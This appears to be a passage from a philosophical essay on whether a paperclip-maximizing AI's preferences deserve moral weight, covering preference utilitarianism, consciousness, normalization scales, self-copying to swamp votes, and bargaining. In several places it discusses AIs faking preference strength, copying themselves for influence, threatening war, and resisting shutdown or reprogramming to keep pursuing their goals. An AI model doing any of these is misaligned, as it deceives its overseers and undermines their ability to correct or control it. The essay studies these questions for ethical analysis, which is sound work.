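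Carlsmith compares such an altruist to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees, though some farmers would have preferred cherry trees. People who believe in objective facts about what is good for someone can answer that apple trees really are better for the farmers. Carlsmith's dilemma is harder for people who don't, because they can appeal only to their own preference for apples.

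If all preferences count, you may end up serving arbitrary ones. Carlsmith imagines a machine that keeps producing AIs, each with a randomly chosen ranking of possible worlds. You will never meet, trade with or hear from these AIs. As an unrestricted preference utilitarian, you would still have to rearrange your part of the universe to suit each new batch. He thinks you might reasonably wonder why you were spending your life arranging the world to fit random preferences instead of building a utopia.

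The problem is worse for merely possible agents. Suppose you could either create a paperclip maximizer or use the same metal to make more paperclips than it ever would. The maximizer would want you to make the paperclips. If you make them for that reason, you are counting the preference of an agent that will never exist. Infinitely many possible agents have preferences about worlds that don't contain them, and nobody could say what those preferences add up to. A preference utilitarian can avoid this by counting only agents who exist at some time. This would still include a maximizer that already exists alongside the programmers.

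Carlsmith accepts the downside of imposing his will to some extent. He would happily put a tennis ball in a faraway box for a man who longed for it to be there, and would make a few paperclips for a maximizer he could sympathize with. But he wouldn't devote much of the world to either project when he could save lives instead.

This seems a sensible way to live, and many people would probably do the same, but it weakens the inclusion argument. An altruist who admits to preferring apple trees can consistently give the maximizer very little. For the same reason, he can give very little to a human whose idealized values he finds as pointless as paperclips. He may treat the two differently because he likes what most humans want, but the inclusion argument was supposed to apply even when he doesn't like what someone wants.

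### Wanting without feeling

The restrictions so far concern what a preference is about. Another possible restriction is that someone must feel it. Carlsmith imagines a conscious maximizer who lies awake in her robot bed, hoping for more paperclips and picturing the steel shining in the sun. He would gladly make some for her, even if she never found out. Then he removes her consciousness and emotions, leaving a sort of mobile factory that turns whatever it owns into paperclips and looks from a distance like a cloud of locusts. His sympathy fades quickly, even though the factory respects property rights and so gives him nothing to fear.

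He doesn't entirely trust this reaction. If preferences matter because they are preferences, it's hard to see why the factory's should count for less, and he suspects that he is favouring whatever happens to trigger his sympathy. But a preference might be just a convenient way to predict how something will behave. In that case viruses, thermostats and forest fires may have preferences too, and he doubts that preferences in this weak sense can be a basis for standing.

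Most philosophers think that an agent can want something without being conscious of wanting it. Mogensen, for example, has long wanted to take a holiday in the Seychelles, although he rarely thinks about it. On an influential account, to desire something is to be in a state that combines with one's beliefs to produce behaviour likely to bring it about. This definition doesn't mention experience, and a paperclip maximizer easily satisfies it.

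In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply such accounts to existing language agents, which are programs that use a language model to reason and keep their observations, goals and plans as text. One of these agents, in a simulated town called Smallville, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on a wide range of theories, this agent has a real desire. If it does, then a far more capable machine that pursues one goal for centuries also has desires.

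One objection is that corporations would also qualify. People say that Samsung wants to sell more phones, but hardly anyone thinks it has standing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a corporation is like a marionette. When Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers, and the explanation of the lawsuit depends on that lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing. They suggest that a system has desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This condition may exclude Microsoft, but it doesn't exclude the paperclip maximizer, which doesn't act through people in this way.

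Mogensen thinks that desires of this thin, behavioural sort aren't enough. Following L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood, two philosophers of wellbeing, he distinguishes them from desires that involve some attraction to what is desired. For example, President George H. W. Bush gave in to some demands from the Democratic leadership, saying he hadn't wanted to but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. He did want to in the behavioural sense, since he did it voluntarily. But nothing about the deal appealed to him, so getting what he "wanted" was hardly a benefit. Mogensen takes attraction to be a positive emotion or something like one, or at least a disposition to have it.

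The definition of a paperclip maximizer specifies only how the machine chooses, so it leaves open whether the machine feels attracted to paperclips. A machine that ranks its plans by the expected number of paperclips and carries out the top-ranked one might be no more enthusiastic about paperclips than Bush was about the deal. If so, paperclips would do it no good in Mogensen's sense, however many it made.

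Mogensen argues that we should take seriously the possibility of emotions that nobody feels, in which case this test would differ from the consciousness test. He cites experiments in which Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but they did change how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. The finding is only suggestive, because some critics think the participants had slight feelings that they failed to notice.

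Mogensen also uses a story by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. On a distant planet, a scientist captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother arrives and begs for its life. The best available theory implies that neither robot is conscious. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, and Mogensen agrees. But Kagan attributes the wrongness to the robots' agency, while Mogensen attributes it to their emotion, since breaking up a corporation arouses no such horror. Mogensen admits that people may be unable to picture the mother's desperation without also picturing her feeling it. This weakens the story considerably, because it works only if readers are imagining an unconscious robot.

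If unfelt emotions are possible, an unconscious maximizer with something like anxiety about paperclips could pass Mogensen's test, while a conscious one that made them without emotion could fail it. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the interests of an unconscious being might matter much less than those of a conscious one, a view he finds intuitive but isn't sure of.

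A maximizer that is conscious but has no feelings may have standing for some other reason. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines beings, which he calls Vulcans after the characters in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that it would be wrong to kill millions of Vulcans to give a hamster a treat. He suggests that autonomy, the capacity to govern one's life by rational reflection, might be enough for standing even in a being that nothing could benefit or harm. Whether a maximizer is autonomous depends on what autonomy requires. It can reflect on its goal and endorse it, but some philosophers hold that an autonomous agent must also value things that are really valuable, and a maximizer doesn't.

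### Does anyone have to be there to benefit?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a bolder view than Mogensen's, that a being need not be conscious for its life to go well or badly. They argue for it with a series of imaginary cases, starting with a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly as a human does but experiences nothing. Those who require consciousness must say that the zombie gains nothing when its desires are satisfied.

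If the zombie is then given a single experience, an unchanging white visual field, this seems to make no difference to whether its satisfied desires are good for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that replacing the white field with constant mild pleasure still makes no difference. If consciousness were the missing condition, adding some should have changed the answer. They conclude that no separate condition was missing, and that a being has wellbeing if it can possess any of the things that make a life go well, such as satisfied desires.

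Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that they added the wrong experiences. In his view, a being needs sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and those experiences must be connected to what it wants. If a future AI wanted to help people and felt satisfaction when it succeeded, most of us would say that success was good for it. A permanent feeling of pleasure has nothing to do with the zombie's aims, so we should expect that adding it leaves the value of those aims unchanged.

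Veit also argues against the principle that anything that can possess one of the good things in life must have wellbeing. Health is plausibly a good thing in a person's life, and plants can be healthy, but it doesn't follow that a healthy plant has a life that goes well for it. The objection is effective because someone who thinks health is good for people shouldn't have to extend moral concern to bacteria.

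Veit is less convincing about why fulfilling a desire without anyone feeling it would benefit only sentient beings. He allows that desires that come true during sleep, or even after death, may make a person's life better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can fairly ask why an event that nobody feels benefits a dead mason and not a working machine. Veit answers that the mason was a conscious subject who had the desire. Most people believe roughly that, but it comes close to restating the disputed requirement of consciousness.

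Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider what the concept of wellbeing is for. If its purpose is to pick out whose interests our ethical rules should cover, so that agents with different aims can live together in peace, then consciousness matters very little, because people could coordinate with a zombie as easily as with its conscious twin. They suggest we should provisionally treat any new kind of entity as having wellbeing if its goals conflict strategically with ours and political institutions could ease the conflict. An unconscious, law-abiding maximizer would qualify. But this makes moral standing depend partly on what others gain by granting it, which is more like a treaty than concern for what the machine wants.

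The sentience requirement is therefore a reasonable, though unproven, basis for excluding the unconscious maximizer. It also avoids the main fault of the Success Theory and of Dworkin's ban, because it doesn't exclude a sentient human's wish for a distant utopia. Sleeping people meet the requirement too, if the capacity for experience is enough. But it doesn't exclude a maximizer that is glad when it makes a paperclip and miserable when one rusts. The requirement doesn't depend on what an agent's goal is, so someone who objects to sharing the future with a paperclip maximizer *because* it wants paperclips can't rely on it.

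### Singer's change of view

Peter Singer was for a long time the best-known preference utilitarian. According to Mogensen, he held even then that only sentient beings have standing, so the most famous version of the theory excluded the unconscious maximizer. Mogensen thinks this restriction fits poorly with the idea that a life goes well when desires are satisfied, since it is far from clear that a being must be conscious to have desires. Singer later gave up the desire-based view for hedonism, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free from pain. He defended hedonism in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek.

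This removes the awkwardness, but it also changes what a sentient maximizer can ask for. The maximizer keeps its standing, but paperclips now count only through the pleasure they give it. A hedonist who controlled the galaxies could fully satisfy the maximizer's claim by deceiving it into believing that the galaxies were full of paperclips. The maximizer would do all it could to avoid this, because it wants the paperclips themselves.

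Hedonism would treat a woman who longs for a utopia after her death the same way. A hedonist has reason to let her die happy in the belief that it will come, but no further reason, for her sake, to bring it about. Singer's present view therefore gives divergent humans a claim to pleasant lives, but gives their plans for the future no more weight in themselves than the machine's. Anyone who wants to argue from utilitarianism that those plans should count in themselves has to return to counting preferences and explain why the sentient maximizer's should be left out.

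Hedonists might still exclude the sentient maximizer, depending on what they take pleasure to be. Parfit doubts that pleasures share any distinctive feeling. He thinks an experience is a pleasure because the person having it wants it, and a pain because the person wants it to stop. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric. On the theory Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, the torment was better for him. If Parfit is right about pleasure and pain, a strict paperclip maximizer could be fully conscious without having either, because it cares about its experiences only insofar as they affect production.

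## How much would its preferences count against ours?

Suppose a preference utilitarian agrees to count the maximizer's preferences, either because it is conscious or because she doesn't think consciousness is necessary. To add them to everyone else's, she needs numbers. Economists represent an agent's preferences by a utility function, which gives each outcome x a number u(x), with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. If the agent chooses consistently between gambles, the numbers also measure how large the difference between two outcomes is for the agent, compared with the difference between two others. For example, a maximizer might be indifferent between a million paperclips for certain and a coin toss for two million or none. The second million is then worth as much to it as the first.

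But the gambles don't reveal the size of the unit. For any positive number a and any number b, the function

v(x) = a·u(x) + b

predicts exactly the same choices as u. If we multiply the maximizer's utilities by a thousand, it will build the same factories in the same order, yet it will count a thousand times as much in the sum. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, make the point with drinks. Utility functions alone can't tell us whether Alice cares twice as much about getting coffee instead of tea as Bob does about getting beer instead of vodka.

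People compare the strength of each other's preferences using faces, voices and their own experience of wanting things. A paperclip maximizer may offer none of these clues, and it would have a motive to fake them.

### Scales that promise an equal say

One solution is to stipulate that some feature of the utility function has the same size for everyone. The zero-one rule sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1:

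z(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalize variance, which measures how widely an agent's utilities spread around their average. If μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the formula is:

v(x) = (u(x) − μ) / σ

They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each theory an equal say, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They define "equal say" precisely in two ways, and variance is the only scale they can derive from reasonable assumptions under both. They call the conclusion tentative.

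Other scales look fair too. The economist Amartya Sen objected to the zero-one rule, arguing that one could just as well set the worst outcome at 0 and make each agent's utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why nobody equalizes the distance between the average and the best.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose there are ten possible futures. Ann, a human, likes five of them equally and finds the other five worthless. The maximizer wants just one, which is full of paperclips and is among the five that Ann finds worthless. The other nine contain no paperclips. The future with the highest total depends on the gap, for each agent, between a future it wants and one it doesn't:

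| What the scale makes equal | Ann's gap | The maximizer's gap | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 1 | 1 | A tie |
| Variance | 2 | 3.33 | Paperclips |
| Sum of utilities, with the worst at 0 (Sen) | 0.2 | 1 | Paperclips |
| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 2 | 1.11 | Ann's futures |

Variance gives more weight to agents that want something rare. If an agent likes a fraction p of the options equally and the rest not at all, its gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). An agent that likes one option in a million has a gap of about 1,000, so it counts as much as 500 people like Ann. This needn't favour machines over humans, because according to the fragility argument, nearly all arrangements of matter are worthless to humans too.

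A more serious problem is that the result depends on how we list the options. If we split the paperclip future into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the clips, the maximizer's gap falls to about 2.0 and Ann's rises to about 2.3, so Ann wins. One of the tests for a scale in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* is whether cloning an option in this way leaves the result unchanged. The zero-one rule passes because repeating an option changes neither the best nor the worst.

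Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would set the scale across all the decisions an agent might face, weighting each by its likelihood. They show that setting any scale of this family separately for each decision can lead to recommending A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Their approach removes these cycles, but someone still has to say what the possible decisions are.

Agents can also lie about their preferences. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no scale can prevent this entirely unless it lets one agent dictate the result or sometimes picks an outcome that everyone likes less than another. A maximizer that would be content with half the galaxies might say that half is as bad as none. CEV is less vulnerable to such lies because it is supposed to extrapolate what agents want without relying on what they report.

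Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that any scale based only on the structure of preferences could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a human being, and that it ignores the emotions people ordinarily use to judge how much somebody wants something. They also doubt that powerful agents would accept equal weight, which is a matter of bargaining. The thermostat objection is more troubling here because it suggests that an equal say is fair only among agents who already deserve one.

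### One vote in ten billion

If ten billion humans and one maximizer each count equally, the maximizer has about one part in ten billion of the total weight. Even if it counted as much as 500 people, it would have only about one part in twenty million. However, having so little weight doesn't guarantee that its share will be small.

Suppose each human wants a comfortable life and is indifferent to everything else, and that one ten-thousandth of all resources is enough to give everyone that life. Total preference satisfaction is then highest when humans get their ten-thousandth and the maximizer turns the remaining 99.99% into paperclips. Nobody else has a use for the remainder, so the maximizer's preference decides what happens to it, even if that preference is given very little weight.

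In reality, many people care what happens to distant galaxies. If enough of them want more flourishing wherever it is possible, their preferences will easily outweigh the machine's, unless the utilitarian discounts impersonal preferences like these.

### A trillion copies

The scales limit how much one agent can gain by wanting something very badly, but they don't limit the number of agents. If the maximizer makes a trillion copies of itself before the count, the copies hold

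10¹² / (10¹² + 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.99

of the total weight, and all of humanity holds the other 1%.

Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* presents the same problem with a human villain. In 2045, Dr. Evil is losing the race to build the first superintelligence. His rivals will run CEV in a week, and CEV gives every human equal weight. He can't catch up, so he plans to scan his brain and make a trillion uploaded copies of himself. He has storage for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but near-identical files compress so well that a trillion just fit. He gives each copy one unique experience in case CEV doesn't count exact duplicates as separate people.

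Dr. Evil is human, so a rule that admits only humans would not stop him. Copying is therefore a problem for any method that counts individuals, and it gives no special reason to exclude the maximizer.

In the comments, Scott Alexander suggested that a good AI would commit to destroying the clones of anyone who tried this, to deter people from trying. Dai asked by whose standard that would be an improvement. Once Dr. Evil's copies hold 99% of the weight, the weighted total of preferences will hardly favour destroying them. Alexander conceded that the commitment would work only against later attempts. Any remedy therefore has to be part of the rule before preferences are counted.

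One proposal counts agents with the same utility function as one agent. A gentler version counts the first copy as a tenth of a person, the second as a hundredth, and so on, so that the original and all its copies together never count for more than 10/9 of a person. But as another commenter noticed, this also turns ordinary human majorities into minorities. A billion people who want the same thing would count for barely more than one person who wants something else. This should especially worry anyone who expects idealized human values to converge. If they converged completely, all ten billion humans would together count as 10/9 of a person, and a single maximizer would have 47% of the total weight.

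Humans would presumably still differ in small ways, so the rule could count them separately. But then the maximizer could make one copy that slightly preferred brass clips, another that slightly preferred steel, and so on.

A related proposal weights people by their hours of unique experience. If the original has lived 300,000 hours and a copy has one hour of its own, the copy counts as 1/300,000 of a person. A trillion such copies would together count as about three million people, which is tolerable. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than brains. At a thousand times human speed, each copy would have 300,000 hours of its own in less than two weeks. Among humans, the rule would also give a baby almost no weight and a pensioner more weight than her grandchildren, which few people who want an equal say for everyone would accept.

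The programmers could instead fix the electorate at some earlier date, say the year 2000, which would exclude every later copy. But one commenter asked why groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000 should keep their advantage when Dr. Evil loses his. If two communities start at the same size and one doubles every 25 years while the other doesn't grow, the first has 94% of the combined population after a century.

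Another commenter replied that Dr. Evil multiplied on purpose, to gain votes. This distinction would spare most large families, since few parents have children to influence a superintelligence. But people can also shrink a population on purpose, and the rule gives no votes to the descendants the Carthaginians would have had if Rome hadn't destroyed them. The defender of the distinction answered that wrongs lapse after enough time, and compared CEV to a will. An heir who murders another heir after the will's maker has died usually forfeits his share, while children born to an heir after that death share only that heir's portion.

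Shulman and Bostrom also consider a fourth remedy, which follows from the analogy with a will. Someone who copies himself might have to share his own vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same powers. If anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to put up money for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would stop them from winning elections that way. Since we would accept these rules for humans, Shulman and Bostrom think it may be acceptable to apply similar rules to machines.

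This remedy seems the fairest of the four, but it treats a maximizer's copies differently from a mother's ten children, each of whom gets a full vote. The best justification is that children aren't copies. They form their own views and often vote against their parents, whereas a maximizer chooses to make copies precisely because they will agree with it. (A sect that kept nearly all its children would be an awkward case in between.)

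Vote-sharing also has a drawback if the copies are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that how a being came into existence makes no difference to its moral status. A conscious copy therefore has the same moral status as the original, and any suffering it experiences matters as much as anyone's. Vote-sharing is compatible with this if it limits only the copies' weight in decisions about the future. A trillion maximizers that want the same galaxy full of paperclips do not need a trillion galaxies, so it isn't obvious that their agreement should count a trillion times. It is even less obvious that this reasoning can apply to the copies without also applying to a trillion humans who all want the same utopia.

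### Claims stronger than a human's

A machine might outweigh humans even if it were never copied. Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to give the monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom think people may one day build such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries. These minds would turn resources into wellbeing with superhuman efficiency. They might need fewer resources than a human, think faster, or feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom also consider super-patients, whose interests would matter more than a human's because their moral status is higher. They acknowledge that this idea is controversial, since many people think nothing can have a higher moral status than a human.

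*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also counts rapid reproduction as a path to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses one individual outweighing us with many individuals outweighing us together. The distinction matters for the maximizer because the two cases need different remedies. Vote-sharing limits the combined claim of many copies but not the enormous claim of a single machine, while the zero-one rule limits the single machine's claim but not the copies'.

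A paperclip maximizer's preferences would not make it a super-beneficiary, because nothing ever fully satisfies them and each further gain requires more metal. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give a machine preferences that are very easy to satisfy, for example that at least fourteen stars exist. A preference utilitarian could satisfy such a machine with very few resources. On the zero-one rule, a utilitarian with one galaxy to spare could completely satisfy a vast number of machines with modest preferences before she had moved the maximizer noticeably closer to 1. The maximizer could still be a super-beneficiary if it felt ecstatic about every clip, but that would be because of its pleasure, not its preferences.

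Shulman and Bostrom hope for a compromise. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing would consider this 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the future could be so rich. The same division would give a maximizer 99.99% of what it wants, but the utilitarian would be much less satisfied, because most of the universe would contain metal instead of happy minds and the maximizer's share would benefit only one machine.

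A total preference utilitarian could go further and say it doesn't matter whether future agents share human preferences, so long as they get what they want. On this view, a civilization of conscious maximizers that enjoyed making paperclips would be as good as a human civilization whose members were equally satisfied. Few humans aim to fill the universe with happy minds, and most of the animals they now breed are for food, so it wouldn't help to reply that humans would create more happy minds.

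The argument is right that the theory has no place for loyalty to humans. But the argument only considers which future population would be best, leaving out the people alive now. Nearly all of them want to go on living, and many want humanity to continue. These preferences count too. Maximizers would also tend to turn spare matter into paperclips rather than more satisfied maximizers, so even by this theory their civilization may be a poor use of a galaxy.

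### When the sum goes wrong

Carlsmith's cases against pure preference utilitarianism all depend on unusual populations. We can test whether a case is an objection to adding up preferences, or only to including machines, by replacing the machines with humans who want the same thing.

In one thought experiment, you can save lives, prevent animal suffering and help build a beautiful civilization. You then learn that distant star systems contain so many paperclip maximizers that building paperclip factories would satisfy more preferences overall. The maximizers will never meet anyone on Earth or find out what you did. Carlsmith wouldn't build the factories.

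Now suppose that the distant voters are humans who, even after reflection, want the Earth covered with statues of their founder. Most people would refuse them too. They object to letting strangers override everything else if there are enough of them, which is an objection to unlimited aggregation. That gives no reason to exclude one maximizer while counting every human, and a single maximizer wouldn't get the factories anyway. Some of the reluctance may come from paperclips being worthless, but the statues would be worth little more.

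The machine that keeps producing AIs with random goals is harder to classify. Carlsmith dreads having to rearrange the world for each new batch. That work would be just as senseless if the machine produced humans with equally random goals, so the case does count against aggregation. However, a paperclip maximizer always wants the same thing, and programmers who had fixed the electorate at a certain date could ignore later arrivals. The case is therefore a better argument for limiting who can join than for excluding an agent that already exists.

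The objection about merely possible agents is even narrower. Adding up their preferences is a problem only for theories that count agents who never exist, and those theories have the same problem with possible humans as with possible machines.

In Carlsmith's last case, a group of sadists each want someone to suffer in a certain patch of desert that none of them will ever see. A preference utilitarian might say that the victim's wish not to suffer is much stronger than each sadist's wish. But even if it is a million times as strong, on whatever scale the utilitarian has chosen, the wishes of a million and one sadists would outweigh it.

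She could refuse to count sadistic preferences, as Harsanyi did, but Carlsmith thinks this is arbitrary if the aim was to stop imposing one's own will on others. He compares the sadists with a crowd of maximizers who want to turn a patch of desert into paperclips, while one conservationist wants it left as sand. The two conflicts have the same structure if only the strength and number of preferences count. Most people could accept losing the sand but not torturing the victim, and adding up the preferences doesn't explain this difference.

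Sadists can be human, so this is the clearest argument against aggregation itself. It shows that some protections, such as a right not to be tortured, must not depend on the total. But a theory with those protections could still give the maximizer a vote on everything else. None of the four cases depends on the voters being machines. The doubt about whether the maximizer feels anything comes closest to an objection to the machine in particular.

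### A share based on a fairer history

In the comments on Carlsmith's later essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Dai made a different proposal about weight. Dai argued that humans should keep their options open, since they could always hand over parts of the universe to AIs with different values later. Carlsmith replied that the programmers could use the same argument to empower only themselves at first, a reply that resembles Arbital's concession about leaving out other mammals.

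Tamsin Leake, another commenter, suggested that the AI should weight every being with moral standing by the influence over the future that being would have had if things had gone fairly. A being's present influence would not matter, so an agent couldn't gain from murder, abuse or seizing power, and victims who are no longer around would keep their share. Leake would tell Clippy that it can have some paperclips, but fewer than it could get by killing everyone, and would say much the same to Vladimir Putin about whatever he ultimately wants.

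This rule has clear advantages over counting whoever is present. The killing maximizer gains nothing by killing the other voters, and Leake intends the rule to apply regardless of how much of Clippy exists when the count begins. It also gives the Carthaginians something, which most proposals for dealing with copies do not.

But the rule needs an account of what a fair history would have been, and summing preferences can't provide one. Dr. Evil steals nothing and hurts nobody when he copies himself, so his trillion votes are unfair only if we have already decided that copying oneself for votes is an abuse. Dai prefers a different starting point, seeing CEV partly as a way of not taking power away from people. He reads Carlsmith as proposing to give AIs power they don't yet have. Dai's starting point favours humans while they hold most of the power, but it also favours the machine once it has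 honestly acquired some.

Leake's proposal is more plausible if it includes all existing agents, even those that would not exist in a fair history, and gives each what it would hold under fair rules. Denying a paperclip maximizer a share on the grounds that nobody would have built it in a fair history would also deny one to a great many humans, whose ancestors would never have met without the conquests and forced migrations of the past. If existing agents are included, a law-abiding maximizer's share depends on whether fair rules give a newcomer one vote among ten billion, a plot of its own, or whatever it can earn by trade.

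## Would self-interested parties make a bargain with it?

One branch of contract theory, Hobbesian contractarianism, would let the machine have whatever it could get by bargaining. It treats justice as an arrangement for mutual advantage. People accept rules because each expects to do better with them than without them, and nobody has to care about anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this branch with the Kantian contractualism of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, in which people want rules they can justify to one another.

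In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government would live in constant fear of attack, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces with others. So everyone has a reason to stop attacking if the rest do too, and to set up a ruler who can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Hobbes thought nobody could make such a covenant with animals, since they don't understand speech and can't accept a transfer of rights, but a paperclip maximizer can do both. It doesn't have to feel anything or be human to make a bargain, so the conscious and unconscious law-abiding maximizers have the same claim to inclusion. The killing maximizer also qualifies if a good enough offer would stop it from killing.

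David Hume added a condition about strength. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to make us feel the effects of their resentment. *Hume on Resentment* explains that he believed we would owe them no justice, because justice holds only among rough equals. They would keep their possessions only while we allowed it, and only our compassion would restrain us.

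The maximizer doesn't need to feel resentment to meet Hume's condition. It could sabotage a power station whenever somebody took its steel, and its neighbours would soon learn to leave the steel alone. A weak maximizer would fail the condition, and if it felt nothing, people might not have much compassion for it either. But humans would be in a worse position if they were the weaker party, because a maximizer has no compassion.

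Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* contains the most developed modern version of the theory. It begins with situations in which everyone pursues their own interest directly and all end up worse off than they would under some alternative. For instance, two fishing fleets might each catch as much as they can until the lake is empty. Gauthier understands morality as the constraints that rational people would agree to in order to reach the better outcome.

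### Dividing the future by bargaining strength

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out what each party to a bargain should get. It starts from their fallback values, which are what they can expect if they fail to agree. Suppose humans and a maximizer are dividing resources worth 1, and each values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. If humans get x, the machine gets 1 − x. Writing h and m for the fallback values of the humans and the machine, Nash's solution is the x that maximizes

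(x − h)(1 − x − m)

If both sides' values are linear, each gets its fallback plus half of what they save by agreeing. Multiplying the machine's utilities by a thousand doesn't change which split gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, so Nash's method doesn't require the common scale that preference utilitarians have trouble finding.

Suppose the alternative to agreement is a war in which the winner takes everything that survives. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and humans would win with probability 0.9, their fallback is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the machine's is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Peace saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, and each side gets half of it. The table also covers a war that would destroy almost nothing and that one side is almost certain to win.

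| Humans' chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Humans' fallback | Machine's fallback | Humans get | Machine gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 |

Neither the worthlessness of paperclips nor the number of humans affects these results. A strong party gets a large share and a weak one gets almost nothing, whether it is a machine or a person.

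The assumption of linear values favours humans. Most people would rather have a secure half of the galaxies than toss a coin for all of them, but a maximizer is indifferent between the two. Suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, war would destroy 20% of the resources, and the value of resources to humans grows only with their square root. Nash's solution then gives humans about 0.385 of the resources and the machine about 0.615, even though neither side is stronger, because humans have more to fear from a gamble. With linear values, each would receive half.

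This theory is a poor basis for the inclusion argument, which concerns someone who could shape the whole future. Programmers in command of a superintelligence would be in roughly the same position toward everyone else as the humans in the table's second row are toward the machine. They could ignore a subsistence farmer, or a whole country whose values they disliked, and lose almost nothing. Mutual advantage gives them a reason to include such people only while others can still stop the project, and that reason is just Yudkowsky's wish to avoid a fight.

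Even a bargain among ordinary citizens of similar strength would leave some people out. Infants, future generations and people with very severe disabilities may have little to offer in trade and no way to retaliate. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't extend to everyone. Parents can bargain on behalf of children they love, but the children are then protected only because someone stronger cares about them, and a weak maximizer that someone powerful cared about would be just as safe.

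### Gauthier's limit on threats

In the first row of the table, the machine gets more than twice its fallback in return for not starting a war. If it had no army, it would get nothing for staying peaceful. Gauthier didn't think a fair bargain could begin from a threat like this. He adapted a proviso from John Locke that forbids people from improving their position by making others worse off than they would have been without the interaction. In his account, each party's fallback is therefore what it could have without coercing the other.

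Suppose humans own 0.99 of the resources and a law-abiding maximizer has honestly acquired 0.01. Trade between them would raise the total from 1 to 1.2. Under the proviso, their fallbacks are 0.99 and 0.01. They split the gain of 0.2 equally and end up with 1.09 and 0.11. Gauthier's own rule for dividing gains gives the same answer here. Military strength doesn't affect the result, so the machine can't demand more by threatening war, and humans can't seize its 0.01 just because it is weak.

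This protects weak parties who already own something. It does little for an orphan with no property, or a newly built machine without property or useful skills, because neither has anything to offer.

The proviso is also hard to apply to galaxies that nobody owns. Either humans or the maximizer could use all of them if the other didn't exist, so whoever takes a galaxy leaves the other worse off than it would have been alone. Locke allowed people to take unowned land if they left enough, and as good, for others. But nobody can leave enough for a maximizer, so on a strict reading humans could never claim a galaxy without compensating the maximizer in paperclips. The maximizer would have to compensate humans too, though perhaps less, since many would be content with a small part of the universe.

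Another difficulty is explaining why the stronger party should accept the proviso. Gauthier answers with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves agree to go on serving them. Once the masters have put away their whips, the former slaves see no reason to keep the agreement. Gauthier concludes that rational people won't reliably comply with bargains that depend on earlier coercion. This is a good argument against relying on a threat after giving up the power to carry it out. But a machine that could still win a war with 99.9% certainty hasn't given up that power, and humans would have strong reason to comply with its terms, however unfair. The proviso therefore helps humans least when the machine is much stronger than they are, unless the machine already cares about acting fairly.

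### Legal rights as a way to avoid war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to make peace more beneficial for both humans and AIs. They consider AIs that have different goals from ours, can anticipate what humans will do, and could win a conflict but wouldn't be certain to. Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI would want to prevent this because it could then no longer pursue its goal.

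In one model, humans and the AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

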